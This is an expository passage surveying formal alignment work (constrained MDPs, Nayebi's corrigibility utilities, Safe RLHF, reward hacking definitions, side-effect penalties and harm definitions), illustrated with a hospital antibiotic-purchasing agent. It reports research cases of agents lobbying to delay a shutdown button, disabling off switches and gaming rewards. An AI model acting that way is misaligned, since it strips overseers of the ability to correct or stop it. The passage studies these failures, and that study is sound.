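The multiplier calculation gives 64.8, which no permitted policy of this form can achieve. At every value of the multiplier λ, the agent does best either by stopping at once or by never stopping, so no value of λ leads it to p = 0.2.

If costs can't be negative, a limit that must hold on every run can be written as a constrained MDP with d = 0, since an average cost of zero means violations have probability zero. But convergence proofs for multiplier methods usually assume that some policy's average cost is strictly below the limit, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) does. No policy can have a cost below zero, so these proofs don't cover this case.

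### Objectives aligned to within given tolerances

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) describes how a sensible weighted sum could go wrong. A company trains self-driving cars with a reward that combines safety (no accidents), usefulness (no driving below the legal speed) and comfort (no jerky movements). One day all the cars stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off empty along the highway, smoothly and at exactly the legal speed. This earns an almost perfect score because the reward has no term for carrying passengers.

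To define what the company should have wanted, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce a verifier $R_a$, a function that returns 1 if a whole sequence of states is acceptable to people and 0 if it isn't. A reward R is (ε, δ)-aligned if every policy within ε of the maximum expected reward produces an acceptable sequence with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R]-\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(R_a=1)\ge 1-\delta$$

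The ε matters because real training rarely finds the exact optimum, and the same reward gives a weaker guarantee when the optimiser falls further short of it. Suppose the reward is the weighted sum with w = 1,000, the verifier accepts any year without a stock-out, and the agent must choose A, B or C without mixing. B scores 110, while A and C score 100. With ε = 5, only B qualifies, so the reward is (5, 0.01)-aligned. With ε = 10, C qualifies too, so δ has to rise to 0.05.

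Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very large penalty makes almost any reward aligned. The new reward, $R+c\,(R_a-1)$, subtracts c from every unacceptable run. If c is 10,000 in the hospital example, A still scores 100. A policy with risk p scores at most 150 − 10,000p, so it can come within 10 of A only if p is at most 0.006. The new reward is therefore (10, 0.006)-aligned. But somebody has to program $R_a$, and the hospital's $R_a$ would have to recognise every unacceptable year, including one in which the agent leaves other hospitals short.

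People could act as the verifier instead. If they judge log(1/ν)/δ randomly sampled simulator runs and find all of them acceptable, the policy is δ-aligned in the simulator with confidence 1 − ν. For δ = 0.01 and ν = 0.05, this takes 300 runs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that people may miss slow harms, such as a chatbot that makes its users happier by making them less intelligent.

They also consider their own definition too broad. If a fleet of cars worked as designed but put drivers out of work and caused unrest, which could happen, the definition would count the reward as misaligned. They propose a narrower definition that excludes harm appearing only outside the simulator. But a hospital might prefer the broad one, because a shortage at the hospital next door could be harm of this kind.

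### Nayebi's five utilities

Penalties for breaking a limit are especially fragile when the limit is that people must be able to stop or correct the agent. AI researchers call an agent that allows this "corrigible". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues listed five criteria for such an agent: it shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent the shutdown, doesn't cause it, builds only successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

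In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 1 for each electric car and 2 for each petrol car, until people press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. The agent diverts production capacity into lobbying to delay the press. If the designers raise the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2, the lobbying stops. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. In Holtman's solution, the agent calculates the balance itself when people press the button. He proves that this solution satisfies all five criteria in a large set of "non-hostile" universes.

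*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) first shows that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, an agent can switch itself off and get zero reward from then on, or rewrite its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. There are also catastrophic states that still bring some reward. The criteria can't all be met because the agent resists shutdown whenever continuing to run is worth more than zero, and rewriting the reward earns more than any plan that leaves it unchanged. If the only way to something valuable leads through a catastrophe, the best policy also goes through it.

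To fix this, he scores the assistant on five separate utilities and combines them with weights. In each round, the assistant may act without asking, propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, or switch itself off.

| Utility | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching off | 34 |
| $U_2$, switch access | minus the expected change in whether the off switch works | 23 |
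| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| $U_4$, caution | minus the effect on a list of other goals (attainable utility preservation) | 21 |
| $U_5$, task | usefulness, between −B and B | 1 |

The assistant maximises $\sum_i\alpha_iU_i$. The weights must fall from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, stay positive and satisfy three more conditions:

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

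$c_{\min}$ is the mildest penalty $U_4$ can give. With B = 1 and $c_{\min}$ = −0.1, the example weights satisfy all three inequalities, since 34 > 33.5, 22 > 11.5 and 21 > 20. If $U_4$ could give arbitrarily small penalties, no weight $\alpha_4$ would be large enough.

The proof compares worst cases with best cases. An assistant that waits but lies, causes the largest possible side effects and fails at its task scores 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10. An assistant that acts unasked but does everything else perfectly scores −34 + 22 + 1 = −11. Waiting therefore always scores higher, by a margin $\Delta_1$ of at least 1. The same comparison gives a margin $\Delta_2$ of 21 for telling the truth and $\Delta_3$ of 0.1 for avoiding side effects. So in the one-round game, every optimal policy meets all the criteria except the one about successors, which doesn't arise there.

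This is absolute priority, with the usual drawback that the optimal assistant asks for approval for every order, whether it is for £12,000 of antibiotics or a box of gloves. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible assistant can do harm if the person approves everything. To prove that the assistant is useful on average, he has to assume a vigilant overseer who stops any action worse than shutting down.

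Once somebody has fixed the weights, the total is a single number again, so separating the utilities can't be enough on its own to avoid the negative result. What the utilities reward matters more, as do the rules of the one-round game, which don't let the assistant rewrite its reward. Holtman's agent also maximises a single discounted reward. The negative result therefore seems to depend mostly on agents being able to tamper with their reward, and much less on adding utilities into one number.

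The second theorem allows for mistakes. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned total utility and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the assistant's plan falls short of the best one. The probability that the assistant acts unasked, switches itself off, lies or has a side effect that $U_4$ penalises is then at most

$$\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

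For the example weights, the first bracket is 1 + 1/21 + 10, or about 11. To keep the failure probability below 1% with perfect planning, the learned total must be correct to within 0.00023, although its true value can range from −101 to 57. Wider gaps between the weights help, but they also magnify errors in the individual utilities. With weights of 400, 201, 200, 100 and 1, each utility would still have to be correct to within about 0.00002.

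This must also be true of every possible history, including situations unlike anything in the training data. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which averages over cases, but the proof uses the maximum error. Suppose the learned $U_3$ scores one false statement as true, in one strange situation that may never occur. The total is then wrong by 2 × 22 = 44 on that history, and the bound rises to nearly 2,000, when any bound above 1 guarantees nothing. What remains is, as Nayebi says, the ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalisation. But nobody knows how to guarantee generalisation to every case, so most of the original problem remains unsolved.

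The theorem for many rounds has stricter conditions. The margins must exceed anything that later rounds could contribute, which requires a very short-sighted agent. For $c_{\min}$ = −0.1, Nayebi's formula permits discount factors up to about 0.048, but it omits the fact that $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ must rise along with $\alpha_4$. Including this lowers the ceiling to 0.1/8.1, or about 0.012, so £100 saved in the next round counts as about £1.20 now. Nayebi's alternative is to clip the rewards.

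The bound also contains the factor $\sum_t\gamma^{-t}$, because a late violation barely changes a discounted total, so an almost optimal agent can still commit one. Even with γ = 1/3, the upper limit of what Nayebi's formula permits, this factor is about 1.7 billion after 20 rounds. The one-round theorem shows which priorities make an assistant defer to people, but the multi-round bound is too weak to certify an agent that places orders all year. The multi-round bound also assumes that nobody tampers with the utilities, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can check every altered agent.

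### Which guarantees survive the training of language models?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, adds a second learned model that rates harm. It maximises expected helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm, which makes the training problem a constrained MDP with a single step.

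Safe RLHF also inherits the oscillation between B and C. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF meets its limit only on average across training iterations. But developers release the model from the last iteration, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) emphasises. In the hospital example, that model might be C, with 2.5 times the permitted risk. Li, Ju and Shroff damp the oscillation by having each update anticipate the next one. They prove that the last iteration then converges to the optimum if training can choose any probability distribution over responses.

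A neural network can't represent every distribution, and strong duality generally fails when optimizing over its parameters. For networks, Li, Ju and Shroff prove only that the last iteration gets close to the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) bounds the duality gap by how far the network falls short of representing every policy. These theorems explain why the methods tend to work, but they don't certify a particular model, because nobody can readily measure that shortfall for a large network.

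*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by applying the penalty for harm when the model answers, so the algorithm only has to find one number, the penalty's weight. The limit still applies to average harm, as rated by a learned model. Strict priority works less well, because fully optimising one objective before the next can be infeasible. *SPA* (2025) reports this problem in putting harmlessness before helpfulness, and instead approximates the order by training on pairs of better and worse responses.

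Entesari and Fazlyab tested their limit on the share of bad cases by fine-tuning models on tasks with half of the training data replaced by harmful examples. At each step, their method changes the update only as much as needed to keep the share of safety examples that get noticeably worse under 5%. On a sentiment task, Qwen-3.5-4B trained this way gave harmful responses to 34% of 700 dangerous prompts, compared with 35% before fine-tuning and 55% after ordinary fine-tuning. On school mathematics, the method produced fewer harmful responses than ordinary fine-tuning (36% compared with 64%) but also much lower accuracy (27% compared with 63%).

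The method's mathematical guarantee requires exact gradients, but training estimates them from small batches, and the noise can push the model over the limit. The guarantee also covers only the examples in the safety dataset. Because the limit is relative to the model before fine-tuning, a model that responded harmfully to a third of dangerous prompts may continue to do so.

A guarantee survives training most easily if it doesn't depend on how the training went. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside part of the data, train the model on the rest and then test the finished model on the part it hasn't seen. From m harm ratings with mean $\bar z$ and standard deviation s, measured relative to the permitted level, they compute an upper confidence bound:

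$$\bar z+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. If the bound is zero or less, the method returns the model; otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The probability that it returns a model whose true average harm exceeds the limit is then at most δ, even if the multipliers never converged. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, but Hoeffding's inequality can replace the test when the ratings are bounded. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%.

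In a separate comparison with one trial per setting, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest of five limits, while the method with the final test met all five. But the certificate covers only the average rating from a learned harm model. An assistant that leaks one patient record in a thousand replies could pass if its other replies score well enough. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that later prompts resemble those in the test, so the guarantee may not hold once users learn to rephrase harmful requests.

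## Goals and harms the specification leaves out

Suppose the hospital's agent learns that a factory fire will soon make an antibiotic scarce. The region's suppliers hold 100 packs and expect no more for a month. The hospital and another across town each need 50 packs in that time. The agent buys all 100, with a manager's approval. It has stayed within its three written limits, but the 50 patients across town get none.

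The managers could now write a limit about that hospital, but only because they have thought of it. For more than thirty years, researchers have looked for conditions general enough to protect things nobody listed.

### Lists of things to leave alone

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, described a software agent that has orders to bring disk use below 90% and obeys by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of standing condition for the agent's planner. Let $W_0$ be the facts at the start, $W_j$ the facts after the j-th action, and $C\theta$ the condition C applied to particular things, such as one named file. A plan satisfies "don't disturb C" if whatever met the condition at the start still meets it after every action:

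$$W_0\models C\theta\;\Rightarrow\;W_j\models C\theta\quad\text{for every } j$$

"Restore C" is weaker. It applies only at the end of the plan, after the last action n, and it gives way if the goal G itself requires the change:

$$W_0\models C\theta\;\Rightarrow\;\big(W_n\models C\theta\;\text{ or }\;G\models\neg C\theta\big)$$

"Don't disturb" takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over "restore". Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each condition. If deleting a file would violate "don't disturb files that have no backup", the planner can copy the file to tape first or look for a different action. The conditions cannot contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

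For the hospital, a natural condition is "don't disturb: hospital h has the antibiotic", for every h. But the shelves across town are still full on the day the agent buys the 100 packs, and they empty later as patients use the drug. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the full starting state and is the only cause of change, so their planner would find no violation. The condition also covers only what is true at the start, so it would not protect a hospital that had already run out.

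The managers could add a condition about suppliers' stocks, then one about prices, then one about the drugs that doctors prescribe when the antibiotic is missing. The list could go on indefinitely because an action can have any number of effects. The planner can also check a condition only if its model has a term for it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that specifying harms is harder than specifying the task because designers can foresee most of what matters to the task, while the harms could involve anything else the agent might affect.

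Some of these effects are also acceptable in moderation. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, so what matters is how many. The hospital's agent has to buy medicine, so a rule against reducing suppliers' stocks would stop it from doing its job. Weld and Etzioni suggested requiring the agent to use as little of a resource as possible, but to meet that condition, the planner may have to examine every plan that reaches the goal.

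### When an omitted goal makes things worse

Leaving something out of an objective does damage only under some conditions, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L quantities that people care about, and total value U rises with each of them. The quantities can't all rise forever because of a resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each quantity. The agent maximizes an objective that rises with J of the quantities, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest.

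The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity left out of the agent's objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by lowering that quantity a little more and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, which both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement,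 the total can rise to 20. If the agent continues, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to 0, and the total drops to 14.1. Anyone who evaluated the system while the total was rising would have concluded that the objective was a good one.

The second theorem concerns unlimited losses. Its condition is that, for every level u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set. Here this means roughly that no quantity can go to infinity in either direction without the state becoming impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, full optimisation eventually drives total value to u or below, provided that some omitted quantity can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an objective and a path on which value keeps returning to at least u.

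The condition rules out, for example, a pack of antibiotics being worth the same wherever it is. If it were, moving packs between hospitals would never change the total value, hoarding would be unfair but not wasteful, and the theorem would not apply. In reality, the first 50 packs treat patients while the next 50 sit in a warehouse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns of this kind are enough for the theorem to apply, if value and resource use are both sums of separate terms and every quantity always uses at least some minimum of resources per unit.

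The theorem applies only to an agent that optimises fully, so an agent that stops early may do good. A neighbour's stock also can't fall below zero, so the loss is finite, but 50 untreated patients is still a serious harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the agent keeps every omitted quantity at its current level, since any gain in the objective is then a gain in total value. People can also keep replacing the objective with one about whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resources. Total value then rises over each short period, as long as the agent never destroys resources for nothing. Without that assumption, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the agent off immediately.

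An objective can also be wrong because it rewards something that people value only as a means. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal brings a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective also gives a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent can get M/20 on average by staying at that step, which is more than it gets by pursuing the goal. For example, if a hospital's agent got a small reward for keeping the shelves full, it could become reluctant to hand out medicine.

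### Proxies that can never mislead

One could give up on completeness and require only that the written objective never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and $J_2$ its expected total under a proxy, a measurable objective used in place of what people want. The pair is hackable if some two available policies π and π′ satisfy

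$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true objective form a hackable pair if some improvement on the proxy reduces the true value. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Suppose a hospital saves £100,000 by buying 50 packs and £150,000 by buying all 100, but buying all 100 causes a shortage across town that does £400,000 of damage. Measured by savings, the proxy, buying all 100 is better. Its true value is −£250,000, however, compared with £100,000 for buying 50, so the pair is hackable.

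Now suppose the managers design a better proxy, which ranks three policies in the right order but gets the distances wrong.

| Policy | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Buy all 100 packs | 0 | 0 |
| Buy 75 | 50 | 90 |
| Buy 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Buy all 100 with probability 30%, otherwise 50 | 70 | 70 |

If the agent can choose only among the first three policies, the proxy is unhackable. If the agent can also randomise, the proxy ranks the gamble in the last row above buying 75 packs, although its true reward is 20 lower. The managers can prevent this only by setting the proxy's value for 75 packs to 90, which makes the proxy rank every mixture exactly as the true reward does.

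Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for models with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If the two rewards don't point in the same direction, some small change in these counts raises one total and lowers the other. With all stochastic policies available, the agent can make small changes in every direction. It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic ones, because these sets also contain small changes in every direction.

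A finite set of policies leaves more room for unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. So an omission can be harmless if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included. This doesn't help in the hospital example, where the omitted item is 50 patients.

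They also state that every finite set containing two policies with different visit counts has a non-constant unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The hoarding example shows why the condition is needed, since two points always lie on a line and a non-constant proxy for two policies of unequal value can only copy the true order or reverse it. The paper also proves a similar impossibility for errors in the agent's model of the world, where even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists.

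*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that unhackability is too strict a requirement, and that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Skalse and colleagues largely concede the point. Their definition counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no training run would find that policy. Hackability therefore means that a guarantee is missing, but it doesn't predict that anything will go wrong.

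*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets a much weaker requirement. Its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to only two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. This seems closer to what a hospital needs. If the reference policy were the hospital's current purchasing practice, the result would mean that the optimised agent is no worse than that practice. The result would not cover an agent whose training stopped short of the optimum.

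### Stating "change nothing else"

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding everything else constant would work if the agent knew what "everything else" was. Side-effect measures try to do without that knowledge. They subtract a penalty for changing the world, whatever the change is. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

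$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. This is again a weighted sum, with the usual problem of choosing the weight.

An obvious choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead considers every state s and measures how much harder it has become to reach:

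$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can reach y from x at once, and it shrinks with the number of steps needed. Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares). In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The simpler penalty was at its maximum either way, so the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the right, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

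Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could earn under $R_i$ after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_iQ_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

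The hope behind this penalty is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals also stays able to pursue the right one, once people work out what that is. Nayebi's utility for caution is a version of the penalty for agents that can't observe the full state and must rely on beliefs about it.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. In each, the agent was supposed to avoid one thing: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, or stopping a pallet that was moving as intended. They also changed one design choice at a time.

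| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | crate, person, off switch |
| Attainable utility preservation | none |
| The same, compared with the starting state | off switch, pallet |
| The same, compared with never having acted | vase |
| The same, penalising only losses of ability | off switch |
| Relative reachability | off switch, vase |

The successful agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off switch. Still, five random auxiliary goals were enough, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal often goes along with the ability to achieve others.

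In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) next used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns, while a hidden score recorded damage to green ones. With a single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration, the agent did 28% as much damage as an ordinary agent on the easiest task and 39% as much on a task with random events, where it also earned 11% more points. On the other two tasks, the damage fell only to 63% and about 75%. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

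These are test results. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli prove that learning with the penalty converges, but this doesn't limit how much damage the resulting agent does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee. Its method adjusts λ while the agent runs to bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after finitely many steps. But this requires some way to recognise those outcomes, and the original difficulty was that nobody had thought of the harms in question.

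Neither measure fits the hospital case well, because both concern what the *agent* could still bring about. Suppose the one auxiliary goal is to get the patients across town treated. If the agent orders nothing, its best attainable value for this goal is 0.8. After it has bought all 100 packs, the value is 0.9, because it could send half of them over by van, even though it doesn't intend to. The value has not fallen, so a penalty for lost ability is zero. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, so with Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.08. That penalty is for gaining control over the region's supply and doesn't account for the untreated patients.

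*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines side effects using a distribution over tasks the agent might receive later, and rewards the agent for staying able to do those tasks. The paper leaves open how to choose this distribution and suggests learning it from people. Learning the distribution from people would bring human values back into a method meant to avoid specifying them.

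### Compared with what?

The table above shows that the same penalty can pass or fail a test depending on the baseline. The starting state is the simplest choice, but it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took it off the belt before the customer could eat it. In the hospital case, every shelf starts full, so an agent could reduce its penalty by stopping doctors from prescribing the drug.

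A second baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so the rescued vase counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. If the hospital's agent had never ordered anything, its own patients would have gone untreated. Their recovery would therefore count as a side effect, and an agent with this baseline could reduce its penalty by spoiling the medicine after delivery.

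Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli therefore introduced the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Accounting for delayed effects requires also simulating what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline removes the reason to undo good results, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it also removes the reason to undo bad ones. An agent that goes shopping and leaves the front door open may let in a wind that breaks a vase. The penalty applies when the agent opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce it. Similarly, if the hospital's agent signs a contract on Monday for the region's entire supply, Tuesday's comparison starts from a world in which the contract exists, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to cancel it.

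Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee when its actions are compared with inaction. It would be similarly dangerous for a hospital agent to stop ordering. Where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, Lindner and colleagues expect the results of almost any action to differ greatly from those of inaction. A large penalty would then stop the agent from acting, while a small one would fail to prevent serious harm.

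Penalising only losses is attractive because it leaves the agent free to improve things. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines this approach with the stepwise baseline. In Turner and colleagues' tests, however, an agent with the same combination disabled the off switch, because staying on did not reduce its abilities and so was not penalised.

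A more natural baseline for the hospital would be what its human purchasing officer would have ordered. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, which uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as the reference. The paper notes that this reference is for judging performance, whereas side-effect baselines are for measuring change. If the officer would also have bought all 100 packs, a comparison with the officer's order would reveal no problem.

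### Formal definitions of harm

A side-effect penalty treats curing a patient and poisoning one as the same kind of change. A definition of harm has to distinguish between them, and between harming someone and failing to help.

Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed a counterfactual definition in 2022. The harm done by action a, after outcome y, is the expected amount by which people would have been better off under a default action ā:

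$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P\big(y^*\text{ under }\bar a\mid a,y\big)\,\max\big(0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\big)$$

Calculating the probability requires a causal model because it refers to what would have happened instead, given what did happen. Taking the maximum with zero prevents benefits in some cases from cancelling harms in others.

In the shortage, let U be the number of patients treated across town, which is 0 after the agent buys all 100 packs. The measured harm depends on the default chosen for comparison, even though the purchase and its consequences stay the same. If the default is to order the 50 packs the hospital needs, 50 would be left for patients across town, and the harm is 50. If the default is an anxious purchasing officer's habit of ordering 80 packs in any shortage, the harm is 20. If every hospital hoards in a crisis and the default is to do the same, the harm is 0.

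Suppose that a trader was ready to buy whatever the agent left behind. With a default of 50 packs and a 40% chance that the trader would have bought them, the expected harm is 0.6 × 50 = 30. If the trader was certain to buy them, the harm is zero, because the patients would have gone without anyway. Many people would still hold the hospital responsible, just as they would blame a gunman even if a second gunman had been waiting to shoot the same victim.

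Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, also in 2022, based their definition of harm on causation to deal with such cases. Roughly, an action harms someone if the outcome falls below a default level of welfare and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the trader bought nothing, a smaller order by the agent would have left 50 packs for the hospital across town, so the agent's purchase is a cause of the shortage there.

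This account needs no default action, but someone still has to set the default level of welfare. If each hospital can normally expect 50 packs, or if the health ministry guarantees 30 during a shortage, then zero packs is below the default and the agent has done harm. If no hospital is entitled to any particular drug, the default might be zero, and the same purchase harms nobody. People could reasonably disagree about which default is right, and the mathematics doesn't determine the answer.

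In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that a harmful outcome alone doesn't show that a system was misaligned, and compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known beforehand. Suppose the agent had bought the 100 packs in an ordinary week, when suppliers expected another delivery the next morning, but the factory burned down overnight. With a default order of 50 packs, the counterfactual definition still gives a harm of 50 in hindsight. A limit that the agent can follow has to use the harm the agent could expect when it placed the order.

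Once the managers have chosen a default of 50 packs, they could simply forbid the agent to buy more than that in a shortage. It is much easier to prove things about a written limit like this than about a definition of harm. The definition is worth the extra difficulty only if the default also makes sense in situations the managers haven't imagined. A fixed order of 50 packs probably doesn't, for instance if an epidemic triples the number of patients in both hospitals.

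## Values that conflict or change

A hospital that limits its agent to 50 packs in a shortage has made an ethical choice, and another hospital might have chosen 30. It is still possible to prove that the agent keeps to the limit, but the proof applies only to the limit the hospital chose. Contradictory limits are a more serious problem, because no agent can satisfy them all and so no one can prove that an agent does. The clearest known contradiction of this kind concerns fairness.

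### Fairness conditions that exclude one another

Suppose the shortage continues and the hospital's agent also helps to ration the antibiotic. It predicts which patients would recover without it, and doctors give those patients a weaker drug. Half of the younger patients would recover without the antibiotic, but only 20% of the older ones. The managers want the predictions to be fair to both groups, so they require three rates to be the same for young and old:

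- **Precision:** among the patients the agent selects for the weaker drug, the share who really can do without the antibiotic.
- **Detection rate:** among the patients who can do without the antibiotic, the share the agent selects.
- **False positive rate:** among the patients who need the antibiotic, the share the agent wrongly selects.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a simple identity connects these rates. If p is a group's base rate (here, the share of patients who can do without the antibiotic), then

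$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{detection rate}$$

Suppose precision and detection rate are both 80% in each group. Of 100 younger patients, 50 can do without the antibiotic, and the agent finds 40 of them. These 40 make up 80% of its selections, so it also wrongly selects 10 of the 50 patients who need the antibiotic, a false positive rate of 20%. Of 100 older patients, 20 can do without the antibiotic, and the agent finds 16 of them. It selects 20 patients, so it is wrong about 4 of the 80 who need the antibiotic, a false positive rate of 5%. A younger patient who needs the antibiotic is therefore four times as likely to go without it as an older one.

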